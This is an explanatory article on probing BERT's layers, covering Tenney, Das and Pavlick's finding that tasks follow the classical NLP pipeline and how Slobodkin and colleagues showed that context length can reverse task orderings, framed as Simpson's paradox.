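# How confounders in probing datasets can reverse conclusions about which layer of a language model encodes a task

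## Probes, layers and the mix of examples

Probing tests what information a neural network holds at its intermediate stages. A researcher runs sentences through a trained language model, records the numbers it computes, and trains a much smaller classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the words, such as their part of speech, from those numbers alone. A language model computes in a sequence of layers, so researchers can probe each layer to find where each property becomes available. In the best-known comparison of this kind, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) reported that the layers of BERT, a model Google released in 2018, follow the traditional order of language-processing steps, from part-of-speech tagging up to coreference.

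Any such ranking can change with the probing dataset, the collection of labelled examples it is based on. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) showed in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* that changing only the mix of short and long examples can produce 196 different orderings of seven tasks in BERT.

### From a sentence to a probe score

BERT is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. These layer 0 vectors carry no information about neighbouring words, so "duck" starts out alike whether it is a noun or a verb. Each later layer computes a new vector for every token by mixing in information from the other tokens' vectors. A model with L layers therefore yields L + 1 sets of vectors, H(0), H(1), …, H(L), each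 with one vector per token. BERT-base has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers; BERT-large has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024.

This section uses the standard notation from *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021). Let f be the language model and f_l(x) its vectors at layer l for a sentence x. The probe is a function g that maps f_l(x) to a predicted property z, such as a part-of-speech tag. To train it, researchers run sentences with known tags through the model, keep the vectors, and adjust the probe to predict the tags from them. They then score the probe on sentences not used in training.

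The language model stays frozen throughout, so training changes only the probe's parameters. Tenney, Das and Pavlick explain that if the model's weights could also change, training would rearrange the model's vectors to suit the probing task, and the result would no longer describe what the original training had produced.

A probe's raw score is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) trained probes both on BERT-base's layer-0 vectors and on a weighted combination of all its layers. They measured F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed and false labels. On part of speech, the probes scored 88.4 with layer 0 alone and 96.7 with all layers, so most of the score came from knowing the word. On coreference, they scored 74.9 and 90.2. The team also tested ELMo, an older model, with random weights above the word layer.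 This version still beat the word vectors alone, but training accounted for over 70% of ELMo's total gain over them.

When a probe does well against such baselines, a simple classifier can extract the property from the vectors at that layer. This doesn't show that the model uses the property to predict words, because the probe is trained after the model and plays no part in its output. Belinkov describes two experiments that point in different directions. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe's gradients to adjust a model's vectors, and the model got better at examples testing subject-verb agreement, which suggests that it does use what the probe found. Elazar and colleagues (2021) erased properties such as part of speech from the vectors and found that a high probe score did not reliably predict a large loss in the model's performance. A low score is also inconclusive, since the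 information may be present in a form the probe cannot extract.

The score also depends on the probing dataset. Belinkov observed in 2021 that the effects of its size and composition had not been well studied. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), for example, probes for malicious requests scored about 99% or more on data like their training set but below 35% on two other collections of harmful requests.

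### Eight tasks in one sentence

Comparing tasks as different as tagging and coreference requires a common format. Tenney, Xia and colleagues introduced one called edge probing, which treats every annotation as a label on one or two spans of words. (An "edge" is a link in a graph.) Human annotators have already marked the spans, so the probe just has to label them. It receives only the vectors inside the spans. The probe condenses each span into a single vector, joins the vectors if there are two, and passes the result through a small two-layer network that outputs a probability for each possible label. Any information the probe uses about the rest of the sentence must therefore already be in the vectors of the marked words.

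Their suite has eight tasks. The sentence "Maria carried the boxes into the cellar before she locked the door" can illustrate all of them.

| Task | What the probe must predict | Words it receives | Correct label | Context length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Grammatical category of a word | cellar | noun | 0 |
| Named entities | Kind of thing a name refers to | Maria | person | 0 |
| Semantic roles | Part a phrase plays in the event | carried; Maria | agent | 1 |
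| Semantic proto-roles | Finer properties of a participant, several at once | carried; Maria | aware; existed after the event | 1 |
| Constituents | Type of phrase a group of words forms | into the cellar | prepositional phrase | 2 |
| Dependencies | Grammatical relation of a word to the word it depends on | boxes; carried | object | 2 |
| Relation classification | Real-world relation between two things | boxes; cellar | entity and its destination | 3 |
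| Coreference | Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | Maria; she | yes | 8 |

The last column gives the context length, which is the distance in tokens between the earliest and latest tokens that the label concerns. Slobodkin and colleagues define it as j₁ − i₁ for a single span from position i₁ to position j₁, and as j₂ − i₁ when there is a second span ending at j₂. If each word is one token and "Maria" is at position 0, "she" is at position 8, so the coreference example has length 8. A one-word span has length 0.

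The measure is meant to capture the minimum amount of text a model must process to make the prediction, but it is a rough proxy. For example, the word "duck" has length 0 in a tagging task, even though tagging it requires looking at the neighbouring words.

The column reflects each task's usual mix of lengths, which depends partly on how the dataset was built and is not a fixed property of the task. In the same sentence, "before she locked the door" fills the semantic role of time for "carried", at length 10. "Locked" also depends grammatically on "carried", at length 8, the same length as the coreference pair "Maria" and "she". In "Maria hurt herself", a coreference pair has length 2. Five of the eight tasks use OntoNotes, a large annotated corpus, while dependencies, proto-roles and relation classification use other sources. OntoNotes marks only the pairs of expressions that corefer, so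 Tenney, Xia and colleagues made the negative examples from all the remaining pairs. That choice, as well as anything about coreference in English, affected how far apart the words in the coreference data are.

Distance is likely to affect a probe's score. In the same study, the full ELMo model scored 7 points lower on dependency labelling for words separated by eight tokens than for adjacent words. Scores fell much faster for probes that used plain word vectors and a narrow window of neighbours. A window of two tokens on each side matched ELMo on constituents but left a larger gap on coreference. If a network needs more layers to combine information over longer distances, a task whose dataset consists mostly of long examples will tend to appear higher in the network, whatever linguistic knowledge it requires.

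### Third variables

Statisticians distinguish several kinds of third variable that can complicate a comparison between two others. A confounder is one that causes both. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), people who sleep in their clothes tend to wake with a headache because heavy drinking the night before leads to both. Among people who drank the same amount, the association vanishes.

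A mediator lies on the path from cause to effect. Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, give the example of income and social position, which affect what people eat, which in turn affects their risk of heart disease. Diet is the mediator here. Comparing only people with the same diet removes the part of the effect that passes through diet, which is sensible for estimating the rest of the effect but misleading for estimating the total.

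Data alone cannot show whether a variable Z is a mediator or a confounder, because a chain from A through Z to B can produce exactly the same pattern of associations as a common cause Z of both A and B. The analyst has to use knowledge of what causes what, and Schuler and colleagues insist on doing so before the analysis begins.

### When the total contradicts every group

Either kind of variable can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison between two populations comes out one way overall and the opposite way within every subgroup. Early Covid-19 figures provide a clear example. *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2020) compares deaths among confirmed cases in China up to 17 February 2020 with those in Italy up to 9 March. The table below merges their age groups under 60.

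| Age | Italy: deaths / cases | Italy: rate | China: deaths / cases | China: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 4 / 3,238 | 0.1% | 194 / 30,763 | 0.6% |
| 60–69 | 37 / 1,471 | 2.5% | 309 / 8,583 | 3.6% |
| 70–79 | 114 / 1,785 | 6.4% | 312 / 3,918 | 8.0% |
| 80 and over | 202 / 1,532 | 13.2% | 208 / 1,408 | 14.8% |
| All ages | 357 / 8,026 | 4.4% | 1,023 / 44,672 | 2.3% |

Italy has the lower rate in every row except the last, the overall rate, where its figure is nearly double China's. The overall rate is an average of the age groups' rates, weighted by the number of cases in each group. People aged 80 and over, the group with the highest rate, made up 19% of Italy's cases and 3% of China's, so their rate has about six times as much weight in Italy's average. If China had the same rate in each age group but Italy's mix of ages, its overall rate would rise to about 5.5%, above Italy's.

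A reversal of this sort can happen only if the two populations have different mixes of groups and their ranges of group rates overlap. If the mixes are the same, a population that does better in every group also does better overall. An overall rate always lies between the lowest and highest group rates, so if even the worst group in one population does better than the best group in the other, no mix can reverse the order. The ranges overlap here, so some choices of group sizes can reverse it.

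The same arithmetic appears in a well-known comparison of kidney-stone treatments, retold in *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023). Open surgery succeeded more often than a less invasive procedure on small stones (93.1% against 86.7%) and on large ones (73.0% against 68.8%), but less often overall (78.0% against 82.6%), because most patients with large stones had open surgery. Stone size is a confounder because it influenced both which treatment a patient got and how well the treatment worked. A patient choosing between the two should compare the success rates for their stone size and ignore the overall rates.

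Age plays a different role in the Covid figures. von Kügelgen and colleagues model it as a mediator, since the country affects the ages of the people who test positive, and age affects their chance of dying. Under that model, the total and the rows are both correct, but they measure different things. The total compares the countries' death rates among confirmed cases, whatever causes the difference. The rows compare patients of similar age, so they come closer to comparing conditions such as medical care, although differences in who got tested still affect the results. Bonovas and Piovani, however, describe the Covid comparison as confounded by age.

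Probing papers also use "confounder" loosely, to mean any uncontrolled factor that offers another explanation of a result. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) calls it a "confounding factor" when a large probe learns the task by itself instead of reading the answer from the vectors, and Belinkov lists a similar worry, that probes may memorise, among possible confounders. Context length is also a confounder in this sense.

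Slobodkin and colleagues model context length as a mediator, not as a confounder in the strict sense. The choice of task affects how far apart the words in the examples lie, and that distance affects the layer at which a probe succeeds. They found pairs of tasks in BERT whose order can reverse with the mix of context lengths, as the order of Italy and China does in the earlier comparison. If their model is right, a ranking that ignores length still accurately describes those tasks on those datasets. But it would be wrong to read it as a ranking of the kinds of linguistic knowledge involved, with the effect of distance removed.

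## The 2019 finding that BERT's layers follow the pipeline order

Language-processing software used to work in stages. One program tagged the parts of speech, a parser used the tags to build a syntactic structure, and later programs used that structure to work out who did what to whom and which expressions referred to the same thing. BERT has no such stages, and it never receives part-of-speech tags or parse trees. It is trained to fill in masked words and judge whether two sentences are consecutive. Tenney, Das and Pavlick asked whether its layers nevertheless do the work in the same order. On their poster for the paper, they framed this as part of the broader question of whether BERT has acquired anything like the concepts linguists use, or has only become good at condensing statistics about which words occur together.

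Two earlier studies gave reason to expect an order in BERT's layers. Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, probed recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence word by word. They predicted each word's part of speech and the labels of the phrases above it in the parse tree. In a network trained to label semantic roles, part of speech was easiest to predict from layer 1, the phrase directly above the word from layer 2, and the next two phrases up from layer 3. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, compared three types of language model. In each, accuracy peaked at a low layer for part of speech, at the same layer or higher for phrase structure, and near the top for pronoun coreference.

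Both teams had already linked the order to distance. Blevins and colleagues noted that higher phrases cover more of the sentence. Peters and colleagues reasoned that phrase structure requires a wider context than tagging, and coreference is even less local.

### The common score

Tenney, Das and Pavlick froze BERT-base and BERT-large and trained probes on the eight edge-probing tasks. They scored every task by micro-averaged F1, which pools all the label decisions on the evaluation data and computes one score from the totals:

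F1 = 100 × 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct labels the probe assigned, FP the number of wrong labels it assigned, and FN the number of correct labels it missed. A probe with 80 correct, 10 wrong and 30 missed labels scores 100 × 160/200, or 80. Because these counts are pooled across all labels, common labels affect the score more than rare ones.

### Mixing weights and the centre of gravity

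The first of their two metrics uses a single probe per task, with access to every layer. For each token i, the probe receives a weighted sum of that token's vectors:

h_i = γ × [s(0)·h_i(0) + s(1)·h_i(1) + … + s(L)·h_i(L)]

The mixing weights s(0) to s(L) are positive and add up to 1, and γ rescales the result. Training adjusts all of these along with the rest of the probe. Tenney, Das and Pavlick take a high weight as evidence that the layer holds more information about the task. They summarise the weights by their centre of gravity, which is the average layer number:

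E_s = 0·s(0) + 1·s(1) + … + L·s(L)

Take an invented model with four layers above the word vectors, and a task whose weights on layers 0 to 4 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The centre of gravity is 0 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 2. Five equal weights of 0.2 also give 2, so the number alone cannot distinguish a task concentrated in the middle from one spread over the whole model. For this reason the authors also report how far the weights are from equal, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

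K(s) = Σ s(l) · log[(L + 1) · s(l)]

With logarithms to base 2, K is 0.2 for the first set of weights and 0 for the equal ones. BERT-large has 25 sets of vectors, so equal weights put the centre of gravity at 12 for every task.

A layer can also get a high weight because its vectors are short, even if it holds no more information about the task. The weight multiplies the vector, so a layer with short vectors needs a larger weight to contribute as much as the others. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, showed that this matters in XLNet, a related model whose layer-0 vectors are far shorter than the rest. An earlier study had concluded from that layer's high weight that XLNet relied on it for coreference. BERT's vectors are about equally long at every layer, so the objection is weaker for the 2019 result, though Fayyaz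 and colleagues caution that even small differences might affect it.

### Cumulative probes and the expected layer

The second metric measures how many layers a probe needs. Probing each layer separately would measure this poorly, because the relevant information may be spread over several layers, and a higher layer may lose what a lower one had. Blevins and colleagues found that scores rose up to some layer and then fell in 11 of the 16 combinations of network and task they tested.

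Tenney, Das and Pavlick therefore trained a series of cumulative probes, P(0), P(1), …, P(L). Each P(l) receives a weighted mix of layer l and all the layers below it. P(0) has only the word vectors, and P(L) has the whole model. The differential score is the gain from making one more layer available:

Δ(l) = F1 of P(l) − F1 of P(l − 1)

The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

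E_Δ = [1·Δ(1) + 2·Δ(2) + … + L·Δ(L)] / [Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(L)]

Here are made-up scores for two tasks in the four-layer model.

| Layers available | Task A: F1 | Task A: gain | Task B: F1 | Task B: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | – | 60 | – |
| 0–1 | 70 | 10 | 62 | 2 |
| 0–2 | 76 | 6 | 68 | 6 |
| 0–3 | 79 | 3 | 76 | 8 |
| 0–4 | 80 | 1 | 80 | 4 |

For task A, the expected layer is (1×10 + 2×6 + 3×3 + 4×1) / 20 = 35/20 = 1.75. For task B, it is (1×2 + 2×6 + 3×8 + 4×4) / 20 = 54/20 = 2.7. Both tasks start at 60 and finish at 80, so task B's expected layer is higher only because its gains come later.

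The denominator is the total gain over the word vectors. Dividing by it makes the expected layer depend on which layers the gains come from, not on their total size, so tasks with small gains are more sensitive to noise. When Tenney, Xia and colleagues gave probes all of BERT-large's layers, scores rose by 26.2 points over the word vectors on relation classification and by 6.2 on one of two proto-role datasets. Moving half a point of gain from layer 4 to layer 24 would raise the expected layer by about 0.4 for relations and 1.6 for proto-roles.

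The sum leaves out layer 0 because its score comes from examples that a probe can label from the words alone. If the 60 points at layer 0 counted as a gain there, the two expected layers would fall to 35/80 = 0.44 and 54/80 = 0.68, and any ranking would depend heavily on how easy it is to guess the labels from the words. For named entities, about 95% of the weight would fall on layer 0, since Tenney, Xia and colleagues' probes scored 91.8 with BERT-large's word vectors and 96.5 with all its layers. The formula also leaves out examples that the full model gets wrong, because no layer solved them. The expected layer is therefore roughly the layer at which an example becomes solvable, among the examples that need context and that some layer does solve.

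Tenney, Das and Pavlick call the expected layer a pseudo-expectation because it is only roughly an average over examples. It is calculated from F1 scores, and F1 is a ratio of totals. If the earlier probe, with 80 correct, 10 wrong and 30 missed labels, gets ten of the missed labels right, its F1 rises by 5.7 points. Getting ten more right raises it by another 5.2. The differential score at a layer is therefore not the share of examples solved there. Unlike a probability, it can even be negative, which happens when a probe does slightly worse with an extra layer.

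### The order they found

In BERT-large, both metrics gave the same general order, with part of speech first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. BERT-base showed the same general order, with each task at about the same relative depth. Tenney, Das and Pavlick describe this as a stretching effect, in which a task centred on layer 8 of the 12-layer model would be expected near layer 16 of the 24-layer one.

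There are good reasons to take this order seriously. The mixing weights come from the training data and the differential scores from separate evaluation data, so the two metrics could easily have given different orders. Every task used the same kind of probe and the same score. The cumulative design also rules out the possibility that coreference came late only because the probe had no access to lower layers that held the answer. A probe with access to a high layer has all the lower ones too, so a late gain means that the new layer supplied something the probe had been unable to extract from them. The same broad order had also appeared in 2018 in networks with quite different designs. Since BERT's training data contained no linguistic labels, Tenney, Das and Pavlick saw the result as evidence that the model had developed abstractions like those linguists use, with the simpler ones available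 in earlier layers.

Relation classification and semantic proto-roles fit this pattern less well. Their mixing weights were close to equal and their scores kept improving through nearly all the layers, whereas syntactic tasks were generally concentrated in fewer layers. The paper leaves open whether BERT represents these two semantic tasks poorly or whether semantic information is inherently harder to localise. A single layer number describes these two tasks badly. Near-equal weights automatically put the centre of gravity near layer 12, and when scores rise gradually across many layers, the expected layer doesn't mark a particular change.

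The paper's abstract places named entities after parsing, in line with the traditional sequence, but their expected layer was low. Tenney, Das and Pavlick explain that many entities need only limited context. For example, a probe can label most mentions of "Maria" as a person without using much of the sentence. Scores on entities kept improving in higher layers, perhaps because of finer distinctions such as whether a place name refers to the place or to an organisation. The low expected layer is therefore an average over many easy cases and fewer hard ones, and it would change if the dataset contained them in different proportions.

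### Early gains and late weights

The two metrics gave the same general order of tasks but pointed to different layers. For many tasks in BERT-large, the differential scores were highest in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick attribute the early gains to shortcuts. A probe can guess many labels from shallow statistics, even if the difficult examples need much more processing. Earlier experiments on ELMo by Tenney, Xia and colleagues support this. They gave a probe plain word vectors and access to one neighbouring token on each side, which closed 72% of the average gap between word vectors and the full model. For relation classification, they added an unordered list of the words in the sentence, and that alone captured more than 70% of the possible gain. The word "caused", for instance, suggests a cause-and-effect relation whatever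 the structure of the sentence. Much of the dataset for a seemingly semantic task can therefore test something simpler.

The largest weights fall on late layers because the two metrics measure different things. Differential scores count an example at the first layer where it becomes solvable. A probe with access to the whole model isn't trained to favor that layer, and it does best by relying on layers where both the easy and the hard examples are solvable. In the invented model, 80% of task A's gain arrives by layer 2, but such a probe might still put its largest weight on layer 3 or 4. This matches the results of Tenney, Das and Pavlick, who found, particularly for tasks with concentrated weights, that the highest weights were at or just above the last layers that still improved the score.

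These results therefore cannot support the claim that "BERT does parsing at layer 5." The layer number depends on whether the metric measures when most examples become solvable or which layers are most useful across all examples. The ranking of tasks changes less between metrics than the layer numbers do, but it also compares averages over whole datasets, including their easy examples.

### Single sentences

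Tenney, Das and Pavlick also looked at how predictions for individual sentences changed from layer to layer. They selected ambiguous sentences from OntoNotes, where five of the tasks share the same text. The poster gives the layers for two of these sentences.

The first example begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", where "toronto" is a sports team and "smoked" means "beat". By layers 2 to 3, the probes had identified the semantic role of "toronto" as the thing acted on. Their label for its entity type was still changing from a place to an organisation over layers 3 to 7. In this sentence, the semantic role was settled before the entity type, although it is supposed to come later in the pipeline.

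The second sentence begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where "China Today" is the name of a television network. The models had been trained on text without capital letters, so nothing in the spelling marked it as a name. At first the probes labelled "today" as a common noun, a date and an indication of time. The part-of-speech label changed to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity label changed to organisation in layers 4 to 5. The agent role emerged in layers 6 to 9.

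The authors conclude that the pipeline order holds on average, but that BERT can resolve individual sentences in a different order, revising low-level decisions in light of higher-level ones. The Toronto sentence is better evidence for this than the other, where the first guesses were wrong but were corrected in roughly the traditional order. Neither sentence shows what caused the revision. The probes for each task were trained separately, so BERT may not have used the role to correct the entity type, even though the role was readable first.

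Tenney, Das and Pavlick presented their work as an exploratory study of one model and acknowledged the usual limits of probes. Later work gave some support to this caution. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) probed a Dutch model and a multilingual one and found that even within part-of-speech tagging, the information was spread over different parts of the network. Fayyaz and colleagues used a measure that scores each layer separately to compare BERT with two related models. They found linguistic information concentrated in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in later layers in ELECTRA.

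The broad claim has nevertheless lasted. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes an "emergent consensus" that language models reproduce a classic linguistic pipeline, in which syntactic analysis comes before semantic processing. It reports that other methods have partly confirmed the claim. Slobodkin and colleagues reproduced the 2019 results on BERT-base but disputed the interpretation because of context length.

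## How context length reverses the order of two tasks

Slobodkin and colleagues objected that Tenney, Das and Pavlick had read their ranking as a pipeline by assuming that a task's linguistic nature determines its layer, when the length of its examples could determine it instead. To separate the two explanations, Slobodkin and colleagues kept the 2019 method but changed which examples counted towards the score.

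### Sorting the examples

They used BERT-base and seven of the eight edge-probing tasks, leaving out part of speech, which labels single words and so has almost no variation in length. Data for four of the seven again came from OntoNotes. Dependencies came from the English Web Treebank, proto-roles from the SPR1 dataset, and relations from SemEval 2010 Task 8, a benchmark of labelled noun pairs.

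Context length is the distance between an example's earliest and latest tokens, so an example with one span can have the same context length as an example with two. In a sentence from Tenney, Xia and colleagues, "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand," the constituent "is a global brand" covers tokens 8 to 11, counting from 0, and has a context length of 3. The coreference pair "Disney" (token 4) and "it" (token 7) also has a context length of 3. However, BERT has to do different work for the two examples. The probe receives the vectors of all four tokens in the constituent, but for the coreference pair it receives only the vectors of "Disney" and "it" and none for the words between them.

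Slobodkin and colleagues sorted each task's test examples into bins by context length: 0–2, 3–5, 6–8 and so on, with a final bin for the longest examples. A width of 3 was the narrowest that kept at least 1% of a task's examples in every bin. Narrower bins would have held examples with more similar context lengths, but the results would have been noisier.

To save computation, they trained each probe once, on examples of all lengths, and split only the test examples into bins. The cumulative method already needs 13 probes per task in BERT-base, or 91 for seven tasks. Training separate probes for each of the four bins per task would have raised the total to 364.

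With this shortcut, each probe is still a compromise between the lengths in its training data. If nine in ten training examples are short, the probe will learn layer weights that suit short examples, and it may do worse on long ones than a probe trained for them. The expected layer of a bin can therefore still depend somewhat on the task's overall mix of lengths.

### Raising the limit on length

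In the first experiment, Slobodkin and colleagues used a limit on context length instead of these bins. For each task, they raised the limit one token at a time from 0, and at each step computed the expected layer from only the examples within the limit. The highest limit varied by task so that the last group would have at least 2,000 examples.

The expected layer rose with the context-length limit, most notably for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relation classification. It would have stayed roughly level if only the kind of task mattered.

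All four of these tasks involve two spans. When the spans are far apart, BERT itself has to carry information across the gap. With an entity or a constituent, the probe receives the whole phrase, however long it is, so the effect should probably be weaker. However, proto-roles also involve two spans, and the paper doesn't single them out.

The groups in this experiment overlap, since the examples up to length 6 include all those up to length 5. Every group therefore contains the short examples, which can hide a different result for the long ones. Suppose short examples have an expected layer of 2 and 95% of the weight in the average, while long ones have an expected layer of 5 and the other 5%. The average is then 2.15, barely higher than for short examples alone. Sorting the examples into length ranges that don't overlap avoids this problem.

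### Two reversals

Slobodkin and colleagues grouped the examples by length and compared dependencies with named entities. Dependencies had the lower expected layer in every range of lengths. But when all the dependency examples had length 9 or more and all the entity examples had length 3 to 5, dependencies had the higher expected layer. They found the same reversal with constituents and semantic roles.

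| Pair | At equal lengths | Unequal mix | Order with that mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies and named entities | Dependencies lower in every range | Dependencies all 9+, entities all 3–5 | Dependencies higher |
| Constituents and semantic roles | Constituents lower in every range | Constituents all 9+, roles all 0–2 | Constituents higher |

Each reversal requires length to affect both tasks in the pair. Dependencies of length 9+ have a higher expected layer than entities of length 3–5 but a lower one than entities of length 9+, so the expected layer for entities must be higher at 9+ than at 3–5. The same must be true of dependencies, because at length 3–5 they have a lower expected layer than entities of that length. By the same reasoning, constituents and semantic roles both have a higher expected layer at 9+ than at 0–2. Length therefore matters even for entities and constituents,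 the two single-span tasks, where the probe sees the whole phrase.

Slobodkin and colleagues conclude that the 2019 results do not necessarily show BERT performing a pipeline of computations. But when context lengths are equal, both pairs of tasks follow the pipeline order. Dependency parsing comes before entities, which fit that order poorly in 2019, and constituents come before semantic roles. For these two pairs, the experiment therefore weakens the 2019 evidence for the pipeline order but provides some better evidence for it.

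The mixes that produce the reversals are also artificial, and the paper presents them as extreme cases. *Automatically Extracting Challenge Sets for Non-local Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen and Abend, 2019) reports that 62% of the dependencies in the English Web Treebank's training data link words at most one word apart. If each word is one token, all of these belong in the 0–2 bin. A dependency dataset containing only examples of length 9 or more would be very different from the one in the probing suite. The reversals therefore show that the order can depend on the mix, without establishing that the usual mix gives the wrong order.

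Some of the bins may also be small. The entity test set that Tenney, Xia and colleagues describe has about 13,000 names, so a bin with 1% of them would have about 130. Using all of BERT-base's layers instead of word vectors alone raised the entity score by 5.3 points, from 90.9 to 96.2. If a bin of 130 names had that average gain, its expected layer would depend on about seven names, and would move if one or two became solvable at a different layer. The comparison at 9+ is most at risk, because few names have ten or more tokens. A bin with 1% of the dependency test set would be safer, because it would have about 250 examples, of which 37 or 38 would be newly solved at the average gain of 15 points.

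### Why the order can flip

The reversals are cases of Simpson's paradox, with length bins in place of the age groups in the Covid-19 figures. The definition of the expected layer determines how the bins are weighted.

Suppose first that the score is accuracy, the share of examples the probe gets right. Let p(c) be the share of test examples in bin c, and S_c(l) the accuracy of probe P(l) on that bin. Every bin uses the same probes, so the overall accuracy is an average over the bins:

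S(l) = Σ p(c) · S_c(l)

Here and below, the sum runs over the bins. Subtracting the score at the layer below gives the same relation for differential scores:

Δ(l) = Σ p(c) · Δ_c(l)

Now let G(c) be the bin's total gain over layer 0, which is the sum of its differential scores, and let E(c) be the bin's expected layer. By definition, E(c) is the sum of l · Δ_c(l) over the layers, divided by G(c). That sum therefore equals G(c) · E(c). Putting this into the formula for the whole task gives:

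E = Σ p(c) · G(c) · E(c) / Σ p(c) · G(c)

A task's expected layer is therefore a weighted mean of its bins' expected layers. Each bin's weight is proportional to its share of the examples times its total gain over the word vectors.

Take two invented tasks with equal gains in both bins, so that only the shares matter.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected layer, short examples | 2 | 3 |
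| Expected layer, long examples | 5 | 6 |
| Overall, if A is 90% long and B is 90% short | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Overall, if both are half short and half long | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Task A is one layer lower at each length. In the first mix, its overall figure is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.7, and task B's is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 6 = 3.3, so A appears 1.4 layers higher. With equal mixes, A is one layer lower again. If a and b are the two tasks' shares of long examples, A's overall figure is 2 + 3a and B's is 3 + 3b, so A comes out higher whenever a exceeds b by more than 1/3, or about 33 percentage points. If the tasks were only a tenth of a layer apart at each length, their order would reverse once the lower task's share of long examples was just over 3 percentage points larger.

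The weight of each group of examples in the overall expected layer depends on its gain from context as well as its share of the dataset. Suppose that 20% of a task's examples are long and gain 30 points from context, while the other 80% are short and gain 10. The ratio of their weights is 0.2 × 30 to 0.8 × 10, or 6 to 8, so the long examples have 43% of the weight. If the expected layer is 2 for short examples and 5 for long ones, the overall figure is 3.3, whereas weighting by share alone would give 2.6.

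Long examples may well gain more from context in practice. *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2019) reports that a probe's accuracy on syntactic relations drops quickly as the words get further apart when the probe has only word vectors, and more moderately when it uses the hidden layers. Long relations therefore start from a lower score and have more to gain, so each one affects the expected layer more than a short relation does.

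A reversal can therefore occur even when two tasks have the same mix of lengths. Suppose tasks A and B each have half short and half long examples, but A gains nine times as much on long examples as on short ones, and B gains nine times as much on short examples as on long ones. The weights for short and long examples are again 10% and 90% for A, and 90% and 10% for B, so the overall expected layers are again 4.7 and 3.3. The natural direct effect, one of two corrections proposed by Slobodkin and colleagues, avoids this because it weights each bin's expected layer only by the bin's share of examples.

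The weighted mean only approximates F1, the score that the probing studies use, because F1 also depends on how many labels the probe assigns. The probe may assign one label to an example, several, or none. Imagine 100 examples with one correct label each, of which the probe gets 80 right. If it assigns one wrong label to each of the other 20, its F1 is 160/200, or 80%, the same as its accuracy. If it leaves those 20 without a label, its F1 is 160/180, or 88.9%. Adding layers can change how many labels the probe assigns in each bin, which changes the bins' weights in the overall score.

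The two published reversals do not depend on this approximation, because in each one all of a task's examples come from a single bin. The task's expected layer is therefore that bin's expected layer, whichever score is used. The approximation matters when a task's examples come from several bins.

### Why longer spans might need more layers

The arithmetic explains how a difference between short and long examples can reverse a ranking, but not why that difference exists. A recurrent network passes information from word to word, so information from a distant word must go through many steps. A transformer can combine information from any two positions within a single layer, so BERT seemingly should not need extra layers just because two words are far apart.

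Choshen and Abend tested whether transformers have a built-in preference for nearby words. They took about 131,000 German sentences of 18 tokens each, shuffled the tokens in every sentence into the same arbitrary order, and trained models to translate the sentences into English. A recurrent model's BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, fell from 22.3 to 19.7 with shuffling. A transformer that learned its own vectors for word positions, as BERT does, scored 24.8 on the normal order and 24.9 on the shuffled one. When the transformer used fixed position vectors, its score fell by 1.2 points.

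Even so, long-distance links in ordinary text remained hard for the transformer. Choshen and Abend collected sentences in which the translation of one word depends on another some distance away. In German, for instance, "trat" means "stepped", but "trat … entgegen" can mean "received", with the second part much later in the sentence. Human annotators judged that the transformer translated 60% of such cases correctly when one word separated the two parts, 54% when two words did, and 38% when five did.

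Choshen and Abend concluded that these cases are difficult because their structures are unusual and the word distance varies from sentence to sentence, not because of the distance itself. Their experiment measured the final translations and did not compare layers. It gives a reason to expect that long examples will be harder for a transformer, but the network does not necessarily solve harder examples in later layers.

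Studies that compare layers mostly agree that long links depend more on the higher ones. In the 2019 work on translation models, distance reduced accuracy by as much as 25% in low layers, and higher layers recovered more of that loss. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) found that attention in the deepest layers captures longer-range relationships. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) used structural probes, which reconstruct a sentence's dependency tree from the distances between its word vectors. In five models, including BERT-base, the probes recovered fewer links as the words got further apart, with the steepest fall over the first few words of distance. Deeper layers of BERT did better on the long links.

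One explanation is that long examples involve more intermediate steps. In "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes", a test sentence from *Derivational Probing* (2025), the subject "senators" is five words before its verb. To connect them, a model has to determine that "behind the brilliant architect" modifies "senators" and that "architect" isn't the subject of "avoid". If it builds the inner phrase first, it can't connect the subject to the verb until a later layer.

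*Derivational Probing* offers some support for this account. It computes expected layers for parts of the dependency tree in single-clause sentences. In both BERT-base and BERT-large, links inside phrases had lower expected layers than links between the main verb and its direct dependents. In GPT-2, which reads from left to right, the two kinds of link had similar expected layers. Not every transformer, therefore, builds small phrases before larger structures, and a reversal found in BERT may not carry over to other models.

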